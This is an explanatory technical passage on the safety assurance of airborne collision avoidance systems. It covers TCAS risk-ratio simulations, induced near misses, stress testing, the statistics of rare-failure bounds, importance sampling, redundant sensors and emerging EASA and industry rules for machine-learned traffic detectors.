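$$RR = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision in an encounter, with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision in an encounter, without it})}$$

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, calculated it from 500,000 simulated encounters. Their model rests on nine months of radar data, with 24 million flight hours and 393,077 observed encounters. The simulation includes altitude errors, with steps of 25 or 100 ft depending on the transponder. A simulated pilot either waits 5 seconds and then accelerates at $g/4$, or ignores the advisory. Espindle and colleagues also quote results from an older model of European traffic:

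| Other aircraft | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, both pilots follow advisories | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| TCAS, but its pilot ignores advisories | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Transponder, no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

(The European figures are for a version with only one of the two changes in 7.1.)

The first column is the source of the usual estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both pilots respond. The simulations count near mid-air collisions, so the estimate holds for actual collisions only if TCAS doesn't change the share of near collisions that end in contact. The 8-fold figure also applies only if the other aircraft has a transponder that reports altitude.

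With the European model, the 8-fold reduction shrinks to about 4.5-fold. One reason is that fewer of the European aircraft were flying level, and TCAS estimates an intruder's altitude less accurately when the intruder is changing its vertical speed. In the US model, the risk ratio for TCAS 7.0 against aircraft without TCAS was 10.8% if the intruder was level and 16.1% if it was not. A risk ratio therefore depends on the traffic being modeled, and engineers have to check that the model still matches real traffic. Espindle and colleagues did so with 10,702 flight paths from encounters around busy US airports in which TCAS had issued an advisory. Below 18,000 ft, 60% to 70% of those aircraft were level, close to the model's 60% to 75%.

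### Near misses that the system causes

A system with a low risk ratio can still make some encounters worse. To check for this, engineers run each encounter twice, with and without the system. Drumm (1996) calls the version without TCAS the "planned encounter". If a near mid-air collision happens in both runs, the system failed to resolve it. If it happens only with TCAS, the system *induced* it.

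Out of 100,000 encounters from the US model, about 310 end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS. If both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond, about five do. TCAS induces one of these, and the other four would have happened anyway. If one pilot ignores the advisories, about 30 encounters end in a near mid-air collision, and TCAS induces 13 of them.

These induced cases come from the 99,690 encounters that would have ended safely. This group is so large that even a very small chance of a harmful advisory adds up, but the ratio stays low because TCAS prevents some 300 other near misses. International guidance therefore requires developers to examine induced risk separately.

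An average such as the risk ratio can also hide a serious fault. TCAS 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when the other pilot did not comply. European analysts found this through modelling in early 2000, and the fault was probably a factor in the Überlingen collision two years later. Version 7.1 corrects it, yet the risk ratio with a non-responding pilot fell only from 9.85% to 9.61%.

The other change in version 7.1 came from monitoring real flights. Some pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" while climbing began to climb faster, although the instruction meant they should climb more slowly. The new instruction is "Level off, level off". A simulation in which pilots either comply or do nothing can't reveal a misunderstanding like this.

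### Searching for failures, and flying

Testing with random encounters finds faults slowly, so engineers also search for difficult encounters. Chludzinski (1999) analysed about two million simulated encounters with manoeuvres timed to create the worst situations for the collision avoidance system TCAS. Their vertical speeds and accelerations extended somewhat beyond those typical of real traffic.

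A later method, *adaptive stress testing*, automates the search with reinforcement learning. The learning program controls the chance events in the simulator, such as an intruder's manoeuvres, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of its first uses. Like the backward search Bak and Tran used to find the unsafe tail-chase, it can reveal faults that random testing misses. But finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove the system is free of them.

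Flight tests check whether the simulator is accurate. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two main test campaigns. They used the data to correct their simulation tools and found several performance problems. A nine-month evaluation in normal operations across the United States then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracker.

The flights alone provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if all 279 encounters had been random samples of traffic and had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per encounter, at 95% confidence. In the US model, aircraft without any avoidance system have a near mid-air collision in only 0.3% of encounters. The encounters were also scripted to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times, so they could not include a real collision course.

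The same kind of evidence supports claims about newer systems. In 2015, MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported studies in which ACAS X reduced collision risk by 59% compared with TCAS. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) expected certification of such computer-optimised logic to rest on simulation and flight tests, as before. They added that the safety community also has to trust the method that produced the logic, because an engineer may not be able to understand the logic by reading it.

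### Three billion hours

Suppose that a function fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, independently from one hour to the next. The chance of no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After $n$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

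Showing a rate of at most one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. Katz and colleagues put the flying time of the world's jet airliners at more than 75 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would need about 40 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. Developers would have to leave the system unchanged throughout, because hours flown with an older version are direct evidence only about that version. A conformal guarantee has the same limit, since a bound with a one-in-a-billion chance of a miss needs about a billion calibration errors.

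The one-in-a-billion target applies to failures that would probably destroy a large airliner, such as the loss of all flight controls. For hardware, manufacturers calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of individual parts and the number of parts that would have to fail together, rather than demonstrating it by flying. Software doesn't wear out, so regulators require a strict development process that links the code to written requirements. Neither method works for a neural network, because it has no parts with known failure rates and engineers can't trace its code to requirements.

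A collision avoidance system is different because it is the last of several layers of protection. If it stops working, airspace rules and air traffic controllers still keep aircraft apart. International guidance also tells planners not to rely on it when they decide how much air traffic control an airspace needs. The natural requirement is for the system to remove most of the risk that the other layers leave, as measured by a risk ratio.

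A ratio is much easier to test than a very low rate. In the US model, two aircraft without TCAS have a near mid-air collision about once in 20,000 flight hours. A detector that missed one in 50,000 of these intruders would leave one near mid-air collision per billion hours, if everything else worked perfectly. The evidence needed for different claims about a detector, with no misses in the test, is then:

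| Claim, at 95% confidence | Independent encounters needed |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 5% of intruders | 59 |
| Misses at most 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Misses at most 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 |

A miss rate of 5% would still allow a useful risk ratio. If the rest of the system had a ratio of 12.3%, and the misses were unrelated to the other failures, the total would be about 17%. Testers could fly 59 encounters, but 150,000 would be hard to arrange. Waiting for that many to occur naturally would again take three billion flight hours, so testers would have to stage or simulate almost all of them.

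A good ratio also doesn't guarantee a low rate. With both pilots responding, the European model gives a worse ratio than the US one. But its encounters are only a seventh as frequent, so the remaining rate of near mid-air collisions is about six times lower.

The absolute target applies again when the equipment itself causes an accident. In the US model, with both pilots responding, TCAS 7.1 induces a near mid-air collision about once in 6.4 million flight hours. Fewer than a tenth of near mid-air collisions are thought to end in contact, so TCAS would induce at most one collision in 64 million hours. That upper limit is about 16 times the one-in-a-billion target. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (Chabert, 2010) made this kind of comparison for two faults in TCAS 7.0, which gave a collision risk of 2.7 in 100 million flight hours, above the tolerable rate for catastrophic events.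 TCAS could therefore prevent most collisions and still miss the target for accidents it causes.

### What importance sampling gains

In a simulator, engineers can at least spend their time on the dangerous encounters. If Espindle and colleagues had drawn their 500,000 encounters directly from the US model, only about 25 would have ended in a near mid-air collision with both pilots responding, and the estimate would typically have been off by 20%. They used *importance sampling*, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. If $f(x)$ is the probability of encounter $x$ in the model and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the engineers draw it, the estimate is

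$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,x_i \text{ fails}} \frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose that all the near mid-air collisions come from the 1% of encounters in which the aircraft would pass closest, and that 0.5% of those encounters fail. If half of the 500,000 draws come from this group, about 1,250 fail instead of 25. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 1/50, so the estimated rate is the same, but its typical error falls from 20% to about 3%.

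The weights are correct only if every encounter that could fail still has some chance of being selected, and in practice that chance must not be tiny. Suppose engineers took only 5,000 of the draws from outside the close group, and an unknown fault affected one in 100,000 encounters there. The fault would add a fifth to the true risk, but 95% of the time the sample would contain no example of it, and in those cases the estimate would look precise but be too low.

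Importance sampling assumes independent draws, which a simulator can easily provide. It also assumes that the simulator is accurate, and no number of draws can test this. If an altimeter occasionally sticks and the error model doesn't allow for sticking, a billion simulated encounters will contain no stuck altimeter. This is a moderate worry for transponders, because engineers know their main errors fairly well, and a much larger one for cameras.

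### What a second sensor gains

Two detectors can achieve together what neither can show alone. If each misses at most one intruder in 224 and their misses are independent, both miss the same one at most once in about 50,000 encounters. Testers can support the figure for each detector with about 670 encounters without a miss, where a single detector would need 150,000. (The combined claim has at least 90% confidence, because either of the two 95% bounds could be wrong.)

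Weather that affects both sensors, such as heavy rain, reduces this gain, and average miss rates can hide the loss. Suppose that haze affects 1% of encounters, and that each detector misses one intruder in 1,000 in clear air and 30% in haze. Suppose also that the two detectors' misses are independent within each kind of weather. On average, each detector misses about one intruder in 250, and multiplying the averages suggests that both miss the same intruder once in 63,000 encounters. The true figure is about once in 1,100, because nearly all the joint misses happen in haze.

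Engineers therefore have to estimate the sensors' miss rates separately for each condition and multiply only rates from the same condition. This helps with conditions they have thought of, but to rule out an unknown condition that affects both sensors, they would have to count joint misses directly, which again takes the full 150,000 encounters. Using sensors that work in different ways, such as a camera and a radar, can replace some of this evidence, although both might still miss a small, distant glider.

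### What learned perception adds

TCAS altitude errors come from a few known causes, so a short formula can represent them in a simulation. Engineers have to determine the errors of a detector trained on images from data, and regulators want evidence about that data as well as the detector. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process (EASA, 2026). EASA's requirements fall mainly into three areas.

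Developers have to control how they collect, select and label the data, and show that the data represent the intended use. Distant aircraft are particularly hard to label. If labelers overlook one faint glider in 500, a network that overlooks the same gliders will appear to have missed none. The test then can't show that the miss rate is below one in 500, however many images it contains. Recording the gliders' positions by satellite navigation would avoid this.

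They also have to declare the operational design domain and test normal, abnormal and extreme conditions within it. The detector's domain differs from the aircraft's. An operator might allow flights by day in visibility of at least 5 km, but a camera's performance also depends on the sun's angle, the contrast with the ground and dirt on the lens. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, proposes deriving the network's domain step by step from the aircraft's intended operation. Werner notes that it is still an open question how to meet EASA's objectives, because EASA doesn't prescribe tools or processes.

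The third area is *generalisation*, meaning that the network performs about as well on new images from its domain as on the images used in development. The $3/n$ rule is easy to misuse here because $n$ should count independent samples, which are closer to encounters or days than to images. At ten images per second, an hour of flight gives 36,000 images. If the network makes no mistake on them, counting each image as a sample gives an error rate below one in 12,000, even though the images might all show one glider on one afternoon. A few dozen flights can support only a modest claim.

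EASA also wants operators to monitor the system in service for falling performance and changes in the data. Monitoring has worked well for TCAS, partly because every unit broadcasts a report when it issues an advisory. A camera system that misses an aircraft issues no advisory, so its operators would need another source, such as ground radar, to learn of the miss.

### Rules and standards in 2026

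EASA's requirements for machine learning are still mostly guidance and proposals. Its Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with a ten-week consultation. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which people may have little or no chance to intervene in real time. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

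EASA began the rulemaking in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications form a general framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for each aviation domain.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use.

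A joint industry committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on machine learning in aircraft systems. It began with a review, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), of what a standard would need before safety-critical systems could include machine learning. The committee is now writing that standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which covers development and assurance and is intended for both sides of the Atlantic. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The target dates announced that year differ: slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the end of December 2026.

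Unmanned aircraft that must detect and avoid other traffic also need sensor standards. RTCA has published separate standards for air-to-air radar and for electro-optical and infrared cameras. A learned detector would presumably have to meet both the standard for its sensor and the one for machine learning.

EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no approval of a learned traffic detector, and it lists assistance to aircrew among the uses that developers are exploring. This is weak evidence that none has been approved, because the paper is a general overview, and an authority can allow particular drone flights without certifying the detector for general use. EASA wants evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A detector that points out traffic to a pilot who is also looking out of the window should therefore be much easier to approve than one that is an unmanned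 aircraft's only means of seeing a glider.
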